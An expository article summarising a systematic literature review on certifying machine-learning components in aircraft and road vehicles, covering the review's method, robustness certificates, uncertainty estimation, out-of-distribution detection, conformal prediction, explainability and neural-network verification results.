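# Tambon et al.'s systematic literature review on certifying machine-learning safety-critical systems

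## The certification problem and how the review was built

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* is a systematic literature review of research that could help get machine-learning software approved for use in aircraft and road vehicles. Florian Tambon, Gabriel Laberge, Foutse Khomh and seven colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal and Laval University wrote it. They posted a first version in July 2021, and the journal *Automated Software Engineering* published the paper in 2022. The review covers 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020.

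DEEL (Dependable & Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme with teams in Toulouse and Québec, funded the review together with its industrial partners Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier. All four companies do business in aviation, so they may one day have to get a learned component certified. DEEL's certification workgroup, with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, had already described the obstacles to certification in a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021). Tambon and his co-authors searched the research literature for ways to address such obstacles.

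### What certification requires of software

Certification is a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, severe damage or environmental harm. According to Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, certifying such a system in practice means evaluating the applicant's argument that the system complies with the regulations, and the accepted way to convince the assessor is to follow a mature standard.

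DO-178C is the main document for certifying aircraft software. Its demands increase with the harm a failure could do, on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It relies on layers of requirements that engineers trace down to the code and test at each level. SOTIF (ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality") covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. Under SOTIF, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they were known beforehand, then work repeatedly to reduce the share that is both unsafe and unknown.

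The word "certification" applies only loosely to cars. Delseny and colleagues explain that car equipment is not certified separately. A new vehicle model must be approved as a whole, and manufacturers adopt industrial standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily. The white paper therefore uses "certification" in a broad sense that does not always involve an outside authority.

Tambon and colleagues illustrate the problem of certifying learned software by comparing two ways to compute a sine. A programmer can use a textbook formula, such as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, with x in radians. For angles between −90 and 90 degrees, the formula's error stays below 0.005. An assessor can prove this on paper and then check each line of code against the formula. Alternatively, a developer can collect many pairs of x and sin x and train a small neural network to fit them. The network may be just as accurate on the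 test points, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement, so the assessor cannot trace requirements to individual weights. The network's behaviour also depends on which pairs the developer collected and on random choices during training. Outside the range of those pairs, its output need not keep oscillating, and if the network uses the common piecewise-linear units, the output eventually follows a straight line in each direction.

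An assessor can compare the output of a network that computes a sine with the right answer, but no formula exists for recognizing a cyclist in a picture, which is the kind of task engineers want machine learning for.

The standards were not written for this second way of making software. Delseny and colleagues note that DO-178C and ISO 26262 do not consider how data is collected and labelled or how a model is selected and trained, and Pagetti likewise identifies the learning phase as the missing part. However, Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that a network acts deterministically if developers freeze its weights after training. Engineers can then analyse it like any other fixed program, but they cannot trace the requirements to the weights.

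Tambon and colleagues split the question of how to certify a learned system into three: what to require of it, how developers can meet that requirement, and how a third party can check that they have. Most of the research they found offers a technique for one particular problem, which mainly helps developers meet a requirement that has yet to be written. They sort the research into five technical categories (robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and safe reinforcement learning) and a sixth, direct certification, for papers that propose a whole certification process.

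### From 13,464 search results to 217 papers

In a systematic review, unlike an ordinary survey, the authors state where they searched and what rules they used to include or exclude papers. Tambon and colleagues followed guidelines that Barbara Kitchenham, a software engineering researcher, published in 2004.

To match the review's search, a paper had to mention machine learning or a related term, such as "neural network", "reinforcement learning" or "black box". It also had to contain "safety critical", "safety assurance", or both a form of "certify" and a transport word such as "automotive", "pilot" or "avionic". The transport words were needed because "certification" alone brought up research on educational certificates. Tambon et al. searched only titles, abstracts and keywords. A full-text search had returned a thesis on the automated design of neural networks because its author certified,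 on the declaration page, that the work was his own.

The search string includes none of the technical topics that make up most of the review, except reinforcement learning. A paper on explainability or formal verification could match only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained the string's safety or certification terms. Many relevant papers don't use those terms there, so the number of papers in a category reflects how often researchers in that field present their work as safety research and is a poor guide to the size of the field.

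The authors searched Google Scholar, Engineering Village, Web of Science, Science Direct, Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, then narrowed the pool of results.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Raw results from the seven databases | 13,464 |
| First cut of Google Scholar results, then pooling with the other six databases | 3,314 |
| Removal of duplicates | 2,914 |
| Two authors screen the remaining Google Scholar titles and abstracts | 1,463 |
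| Two authors apply the inclusion and exclusion criteria | 249 |
| Further reading removes 24 papers as out of scope | 225 |
| The quality score removes 12 | 213 |
| Reference lists add 4 | 217 |

Google Scholar supplied 11,912 of the raw results, 88 short of the maximum possible. The service returns at most 1,000 results per search, and Tambon et al. ran two searches for each of six years, so they could have received no more than 12,000. Each of the twelve searches must therefore have returned at least 912 results. Most or all of them probably reached the limit, in which case Google's ranking determined which matches the team never saw. The other six databases partly make up for this, but nobody can say by how much.

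The paper reports removing 398 duplicates, but its totals before and after that step differ by 400. This small mismatch does not affect the findings.

At the eligibility step, the authors accepted papers on certifying a learned system directly and on general techniques that might help. They rejected papers that use machine learning to improve something else (such as software testing), papers that only raise accuracy, and techniques that apply only within one field, such as medicine. They also excluded papers that were not in English or that their institutional subscriptions did not cover. The review does not cover hardware faults or security. Its statement of scope also excludes privacy, yet its inclusion criteria list data privacy among the properties that a useful technique might improve.

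The authors also meant to exclude surveys, research proposals, position papers and workshop papers, but several papers in the final table appeared at workshops. The rule itself may have weakened the review more than these lapses did, because people in a young field often use these formats to argue about what a standard should require, or what evidence an assessor should accept, before anyone has an experiment to report. Without them, the pool covers techniques well but has less on certification itself.

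### The quality score

Two reviewers read each of the 225 remaining papers in full and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven common questions. They assessed whether the paper defines its objective and its context clearly, whether it brings value to academia or industry, whether results support its findings, whether it analyses its limitations, and whether it defines and justifies its methodology and its experiment. A paper needed at least 7 of the 14 points from each reviewer. If the two still disagreed after discussion, a third reviewer decided.

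Seven is a low pass mark. A paper with full marks for objective, context and value has six points and needs only one more for its findings, so in principle it could pass with zero for limitations, methodology and experiment. Only 12 papers failed, about one in twenty, so the score had little effect on which papers were included.

The reviewers gave each paper a separate topic score for relevance, and it needed at least 1 out of 2. If a paper proposed a direct way to comply with a certification standard, they scored how far it did so. If it proposed a general technique, they averaged two marks, one for whether the technique can help certify a safety-critical system and one for whether its authors tried it on a transport system. For example, a paper on a robustness method tested only on images of handwritten digits can get 2 for the first mark and 0 for the second, which average to 1, so it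 passes.

Because the review includes general techniques, its selection rules don't guarantee that each one has been tried on a vehicle or even a driving simulator, though readers of a review of transport safety might well assume so. A stricter rule would have excluded methods that could later be adapted to cars or aircraft.

### How far the two readers agreed

Narrowing the pool from 1,463 papers to 249 involved the most judgement. Two authors independently screened the titles and abstracts, reading introductions and conclusions where they needed more information. They agreed on accepting 163 papers and rejecting 1,000, but disagreed on 300. They settled those 300 in meetings and accepted 86.

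Tambon and colleagues report no agreement statistic for this step, so the following calculation is not theirs, though it uses only their counts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader accepts papers. The readers agreed on 1,163 of 1,463 papers, so pₒ = 0.795. The value of pₑ depends on how the 300 disagreements split, which the paper does not specify, but the two extreme splits give its range.

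- **Even split.** Each reader accepts 163 + 150 = 313 papers, or 21.4%. Then pₑ = 0.214² + 0.786² = 0.664, and κ = 0.131 / 0.336 = 0.39.
- **All one way.** One reader accepts 463 papers (31.6%) and the other 163 (11.1%). Then pₑ = 0.316 × 0.111 + 0.684 × 0.889 = 0.643, and κ = 0.152 / 0.357 = 0.43.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb calls values up to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", so this result is on the border between the two. The 79% raw agreement looks better mainly because most of the pool was easy to reject. Of the 463 papers that at least one reader wanted to accept, both readers initially agreed on accepting only 163, about 35%.

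Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, as rejection was here. The readers also discussed every conflict, as a review team should. But about a third of the 249 papers were included only after these discussions, and a different pair of readers could have ended up with a noticeably different set. That makes small differences between the review's categories hard to interpret. It doesn't affect the explanations of how individual techniques work, which depend on the papers they describe.

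Two reviewers read each paper in full, and the authors asked some of the researchers whose work they covered to comment on the relevant passages. These checks guard against misreading, but relevant papers could still have been missed. The authors also put a replication package on GitHub with the list of selected papers, the answers to the quality questions and their summaries, so that outsiders can check the selection.

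The review is also limited by its date range, 2015 to September 2020. The start date probably excluded little, since the authors found that keywords related to certification became common only after 2017. The end date was a bigger limitation because the number of papers was rising quickly, and the newest work in the review was more than a year old by the time the journal version appeared.

### Comparison with other reviews

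Other surveys cover parts of the same subject. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* deals with avionics and concentrates on robustness and explainability. The DEEL white paper covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, whereas Tambon and colleagues also include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The later *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) has a wider scope that includes industrial as well as transport systems.

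The most similar review is by Zhang and Li, who examined the testing and verification of control software that relies on neural networks. They covered January 2011 to November 2018 and looked at safety-critical systems in general, including healthcare, robots and vehicles. Unlike Tambon and colleagues, they also included resilience to failures, which is the subject of 11 of their 83 papers. These failures include hardware faults, such as the errors that radiation causes in chips.

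Zhang and Li's database search produced 950 distinct papers, of which 27 passed their filters. They then followed the reference lists of those 27 and added another 56, so two thirds of their final pool came from citations. Tambon and colleagues found only 4 of their 217 papers this way. Following references brings in influential work whatever vocabulary it uses, but it biases the pool towards whatever the starting papers cite. Relying almost wholly on a keyword search avoids that bias but misses relevant work that the keywords don't match. This probably explains part of the difference in content between the two reviews. Interpretability accounts for 31 of Zhang and Li's 83 papers, and many of these describe general methods for explaining a network's output, with no particular link to safety.

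Zhang and Li grouped their papers under five research goals: robustness, resilience to failures, completeness of testing, assurance of safety properties, and interpretability. They then mapped the papers onto IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, from which ISO 26262 derives. They listed the properties that the standard calls for in four phases of the software life cycle and noted which papers contribute to each property.

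This kind of exercise can reveal a requirement that nobody has worked on, which sorting papers by topic cannot. Zhang and Li found many papers on correctness and fault tolerance, few on whether tests are repeatable, and none on defence against common cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once. Engineers often guard against breakdowns by running redundant units in parallel. But if the units are similar neural networks that all receive data from the same faulty sensor, they may all make the same mistake, in which case the redundancy gives no protection.

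## Robustness, uncertainty and explainability

An assessor cannot trace requirements to a neural network's weights, so assurance has to come from other evidence about the network's behaviour. Tambon and colleagues begin with how well a network withstands changed inputs, whether it indicates high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and whether an engineer can find out why it produced a particular output.

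### Robustness

Developers train a camera system on a finite set of pictures, and a certifier wants evidence that it will also work on the different pictures it receives in use. Distributional shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. It often arises without malicious intent, for example when a car's system is trained on pictures from sunny days and then used in the rain.

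An adversarial example is a deliberate case: someone changes an input so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model's answer changes. One of the first recipes for making them, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the right answer, θ the network's weights and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attack moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

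The method works because thousands of tiny changes add up. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose each value has a weight of 0.01 in a score, and the attack shifts each value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score then moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.02. A network can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still have adversarial examples close to almost every input.

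Adversarial training is the standard defence. It sets up a contest between the weights and the perturbation δ, which can be anything in an allowed set S:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, developers attack the current network during training, then adjust the weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an attack finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so training minimises a lower bound on the inner maximum, the true worst-case loss. Developers can only measure the result against known attacks, and better attacks later broke many defences that had looked strong. The best network of this kind reaches 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, after training on 300 million generated images. Its developers estimate that getting close to the method's ceiling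 of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the existing network.

A Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. A network f is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and z,

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖

so its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the top two scores differ by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/(L√2) can alter the answer. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises. With a margin of 1 and L = 5, the safe radius is 1/(5√2), or about 0.14. Computing it takes one run of the network.

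That radius is a distance over all pixel values together, and 0.14 is almost exactly 36/255, a common radius in benchmarks. Within it, an attacker could change one value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step. Fog changes a picture far more than that, so a certificate of this size doesn't show that a model is robust to weather.

A small Lipschitz constant L is hard to obtain. Computing an ordinary network's exact constant is intractable, and multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. A wide margin doesn't make a network robust if L is large. Brau and colleagues give an example in which changing an image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to eliminate an ordinary network's margin of 10.2, while a network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Designers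 therefore constrain every layer so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and train it to produce wide margins.

In 2022, Tambon and colleagues judged robustness to be the only property with rigorous guarantees, and urged researchers to investigate training methods of this kind extensively. The methods have since improved a good deal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them up to two billion parameters, with these results:

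| Test images | Certified radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Sorting ImageNet's ordinary photographs into its many categories is harder than telling a few kinds of road user apart. Even so, a component that is wrong on 43% of its inputs is not a promising candidate for certification, and accuracy is lower still at the larger radius.

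Assessors have other reasons to be careful with these certificates. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that confidently mistakes a cyclist for a post will do so throughout the certified radius. Attention layers, which are central to the transformer networks behind much of recent AI, have no Lipschitz bound in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii. The program that calculates the certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable flaws in one widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so the estimate can be too low, which makes the certified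 radius too large.

Evidence from driving systems is still experimental. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested adversarial training and several other defences on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in production, and found that each had strengths and limitations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that tampering with a stop sign made a vehicle's recognition of it dangerously erratic. When severe sun glare was added, a combination that no certificate with a radius of 0.14 covers, the vehicle could not reliably detect the sign within the safety margins.

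### Uncertainty estimates

A certifier would like a component that can make mistakes to flag its unreliable answers, so that a backup can take over. Two kinds of uncertainty can make an answer unreliable. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. For example, a distant object may be too blurred to identify as a cyclist or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more training examples can reduce it. For example, a network may be uncertain about cargo bikes because it was trained on very few images of them.

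The usual way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, loss attenuation, gives the network two outputs, a prediction f(x) and a noise level σ(x). Training minimises the average of

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x)

Suppose the prediction is off by 2. The loss is 4/2 + log 1 = 2 if the estimated noise σ is 1, 4/8 + log 2 ≈ 1.19 if σ is 2, and about 1.51 if σ is 4. Training therefore favours a σ that matches the typical error on inputs of that kind. But the network also learns σ from its training data, so σ can be as wrong as the prediction when the input is unfamiliar.

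The best-known technique for estimating epistemic uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step of training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues this in service. The system runs the same image through the network perhaps 30 times, with different neurons off each time, and uses the spread of the answers as its estimate of uncertainty. The answers tend to agree when the training data was sufficient to determine the result. Needing 30 runs instead of one is a real obstacle in a moving vehicle. Researchers have proposed versions that need only one run.

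Engineers cannot check uncertainty estimates directly because the true uncertainty of a prediction is unknown. Tambon and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the estimates by how well they predict errors. One test sets a confidence threshold, then measures the mistakes above it as a share of all inputs and counts the correct answers above it. Both measurements are necessary because a system could avoid confident mistakes by rejecting every input.

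Uncertainty estimates should also be calibrated. If a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be right. Many networks are poorly calibrated, but a simple method called temperature scaling often helps. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, which developers choose on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. For numerical predictions, such as the edges of a box around a pedestrian, researchers disagree on what calibration means. Some compare predicted ranges with how often the true value falls inside them, while others compare the stated uncertainty with the average squared error.

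### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Calibration on familiar data is little help with an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be trusted. The simplest OOD detector uses softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the largest probability falls below a threshold, the system rejects the input.

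The probabilities always sum to one over the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only on cars and bicycles must divide the full probability between them, even when the camera shows a horse. Confidence can also rise as inputs move further from the training data, because a piecewise-linear network's scores eventually follow straight lines, like the sine network's output. If two scores grow from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, the top probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99995.

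Later detectors use the network's internal representations of inputs. The Mahalanobis method, for example, measures how far an input's representation lies from those of the training classes. Tambon and colleagues' main objection, to these and earlier detectors alike, is to how they are tested. Researchers typically train a network on one dataset, such as handwritten digits, and check whether the detector rejects images from another, such as printed letters. A good score on this test is weak evidence that the detector will work on everything else a car might meet. A certifier needs a bound on false negatives, meaning OOD inputs that the detector accepts as safe, and no detector in the review had one.

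*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), which compares detectors across seventeen kinds of image, strongly supports this objection. The Mahalanobis method has the best average result but fails on ImageNet, while the detector with the best worst-case result does badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The test sets can also be faulty. A traditional benchmark labels one image as far from ImageNet, although it is a copy of an ImageNet picture.

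*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of test set matters. It sets each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measures the share of unfamiliar images that also get through. For one strong network, this share averages 21.2% on other datasets and 65.0% on the new one. No combination of network and detector gets below 64.4% on the new dataset. Results can be even worse outside image classification. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting material properties, the best detector that had no OOD examples to learn from averages 0.531 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

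### Conformal prediction

Unlike OOD detectors, conformal prediction provides a bound on the error rate. Engineers take a trained network and a separate calibration set, then adjust a margin or threshold until the error rate on that set is within a chosen limit. The error rate in service will then stay within that limit on average, regardless of how good the network is, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. More precisely, the calibration and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information.

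Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to camera-based aircraft landing, in work involving Airbus. Later steps of the landing system need a box that contains the whole runway, so the method enlarges the detector's box. To cover all four edges 90% of the time, it calibrates each edge to 97.5%. For instance, if 97.5% of left edges in the calibration set are at most 12 pixels off, the system moves the left edge outwards by 12 pixels. This only helps when the detector has found the runway, since otherwise there is no box to enlarge.

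Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated the detection threshold itself, so that missed objects count. Lowering the threshold catches more objects but raises more false alarms. For a miss budget α and n calibration images, they choose the highest threshold at which the average share of missed objects, R, satisfies

n/(n+1) · R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

With 99 images and a budget of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%. The margin of 0.8 percentage points accounts for the limited sample size.

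They tested this on road images with a standard detector and a 20% limit on missed objects. When they calibrated separately for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 18.8–19.4% of objects, with 1.6–6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43–117 false alarms per image, which would make a braking system unusable.

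The night result shows why conformal prediction only partly addresses the objection about OOD inputs. It bounds the misses as long as conditions match the calibration set, but gives no warning when they stop matching. Separate thresholds also work only if the car can identify the current conditions, and the team's attempts to estimate the weather from the camera alone did not isolate fog. The guarantee holds only on average across images, and a budget that allows a fifth of objects to be missed is acceptable only in research.

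Taylor and colleagues propose instead that the engineer decide how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system should then keep any detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 10% when λ = 9. This rule depends on calibrated probabilities, and the team has not yet added a guarantee on misses.

### Explainability

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a wrong output to the line of code that caused it. Certifiers would like to do something similar for neural networks. One option is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, but simple models tend to be less accurate. Tambon and colleagues found far more work on post-hoc explanations, which developers add to a finished model.

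LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the basic method of this kind. To explain a model's answer f(x), it generates many variations z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises the infidelity

E[(f(z) − g(z))²], with z drawn from a neighbourhood of x

The weights of g show how much each feature mattered near x. A related method, LORE, fits a small decision tree. An engineer can read the tree to get a rule in words or a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

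High infidelity is a good reason to discard an explanation, but low infidelity doesn't make it the right one, because the result depends on the neighbourhood chosen. Take the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x), a straight line with a fine ripple. Very close to x = 0 its slope is 2, but a line fitted between −1 and 1 has a slope of about 1. Each line fits its own neighbourhood almost perfectly, yet the first gives x about twice as much weight as the second.

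For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. Researchers can make one by searching for either the smallest part of the image that keeps the class probability high or the smallest part whose removal makes it drop sharply. This search closely resembles an adversarial attack, so it can pick out meaningless specks that happen to affect the network's output. Some researchers guard against this by restricting the search to features that the network detected in the original image.

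A common way to test a saliency map is to blank out pixels in order of supposed importance and record how fast the class probability drops. But a half-blanked picture is unlike the training data, so the drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar image rather than the loss of important pixels. Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because no one has a true explanation to compare them with.

Tambon and colleagues recommend judging explanations, at least in the short term, by how useful they are for debugging a model and improving its training. Their example is a driver-assistance system for detecting electric-vehicle charging posts. Nowak and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps for images in which the detector had failed and saw that it was responding strongly to pedestrians in the background. They then added training images of pedestrians without charging posts.

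A map used this way suggests a fault, which the developers can check by changing the data and testing the network again, so nobody has to prove that the map is faithful. An assessor could reasonably accept those test results as evidence, but would have much less reason to accept the map on its own.

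## Verification, testing, data quality and safe reinforcement learning

A saliency map can point to a fault, but someone still has to check whether the network meets its requirements. Tambon and colleagues use "verification" for any check, by mathematical proof or by testing, of whether a finished model has a stated property. Unlike robust training, verification does not change the network's weights. If the network fails the check and the developers retrain it, they have to verify it again because its weights have changed.

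### Formal verification

Reluplex, one of the best-known formal tools in the review, answers one kind of question about a network f:

Is there an input x in the set X whose output f(x) falls in the set Y?

Linear inequalities define both sets, and engineers usually choose Y to contain the outputs they want to rule out. For example, X could be every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y every output that means "clear of conflict". An "unsatisfiable" result proves that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in those situations. A "satisfiable" result includes a specific x, which engineers can run through the network to reproduce the fault. If the tool runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

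Reluplex works on networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check whether the property being verified holds. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. Reluplex avoids trying most of them, but the computation required can still grow very rapidly with network size.

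Bounding methods initially avoid this enumeration. They push the whole input set through the network layer by layer and calculate a range for each output. Let L be the lower bound on the predicted class's score, and U the highest upper bound on any other class's score. If L > U, the network predicts the same class for every input in the set.

If L ≤ U, the network may still be safe, because the bounds can be loose. Suppose the predicted class always scores 1.5, and its only rival scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives U = 2 and the check fails. But the two terms are never both positive. If the tool splits the range at x = 0 and bounds each half separately, it gets U = 1 both times, which proves the property. Combining bounding and splitting this way is called branch and bound.

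Other tools compute the reachable set, which is all the outputs the network can produce from X. Many compute a slightly larger set that is easier to describe. If this larger set contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe for X, but any unsafe outputs it does contain may be ones the network cannot produce.

### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic is a very large table, which researchers trained 45 small networks to replace. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs describing the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as turning left. The usual benchmark tests four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

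That has changed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 47 cases, the tools answered by finding an input that violates the property, not by proving safety.

Eleven teams entered, up from eight in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on graphics processors. These are some of its results:

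| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult questions about robustly trained image classifiers | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result shows that parameter count alone no longer determines whether verification is feasible. However, some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a few pixels, which makes the set of possible inputs much easier to bound. The 63.3% success rate is for 60 difficult questions, 18 of which the organisers took from cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Across all 60,000 questions about the same networks, α,β-CROWN had timed out on only 5%.

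The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for road vehicles. No tool proved any property, and the winning tool found a misclassification within the allowed pixel changes in 36 of 45 cases. Two of the three networks had scored above 95% on ordinary German test images.

An assessor would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool with a late bug in its output, had 955 such errors, NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second. Some false proofs may also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than any other tool, but the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing unsound proofs because its designers had removed nearly all the images with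 known adversarial examples. In the long run, the organisers want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

Faster tools don't remove the other limit that Tambon and colleagues name, which is that someone has to write down the property to be verified. This is possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. No one can describe a cyclist that way in pixel values, so the image benchmarks only test robustness, meaning whether the answer stays the same for images close to a particular photograph.

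### Correcting a network with a lookup table

Ten properties cover only a small part of what ACAS Xu has to do. The full specification is the original table. Even in reduced form, the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight-management computer may have 512 MB. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use networks to compress such tables and then correct every error the networks make on the table's grid.

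They train each network on the whole table, with no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise a known function. They then run the network on every grid point and store the points where its advice is wrong, along with the right advice, in a small lookup table. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and checks the small table for it. If it finds no entry, it uses the network.

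They built this for two simplified, open-source relatives of the real systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and lookup table together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit on the flight computer. VCAS has a small error rate but still needs roughly 800,000 stored corrections, which take up over 99% of its memory. A more accurate network makes the system smaller but not more correct, because the lookup table corrects all of the network's errors.

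The guarantee holds only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about one every 9 degrees, and a bearing between two values gets the advice for the nearest point. The original tables interpolate instead. An earlier design used formal tools to prove agreement over whole regions between grid points, but only for one moment in the encounter and one pair of speeds.

The systems are also much simpler than the real ones. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. And the method needs a complete table of right answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for a camera system.

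### Coverage as a measure of testing

When engineers cannot obtain a proof, they test, and they need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. A decision that joins ten conditions with "and" needs 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

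Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a neural network, because the network's code runs much the same additions and multiplications for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input could execute all the code of most systems they tested while activating less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests pushes above a threshold.

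Tambon and colleagues print the formula for a test set T, with N the set of neurons and τ the threshold, as

NC(T) = #{n in N : out(n, x) ≥ τ for all x in T} / #N

Read literally, this counts a neuron only if every test activates it. For example, in a network with four neurons, test A might activate neurons 1 and 2, test B neurons 2 and 3, and test C only neuron 4.

| Tests run | Coverage if one test is enough | Coverage if every test must activate the neuron |
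|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| A and B | 75% | 25% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 0% |

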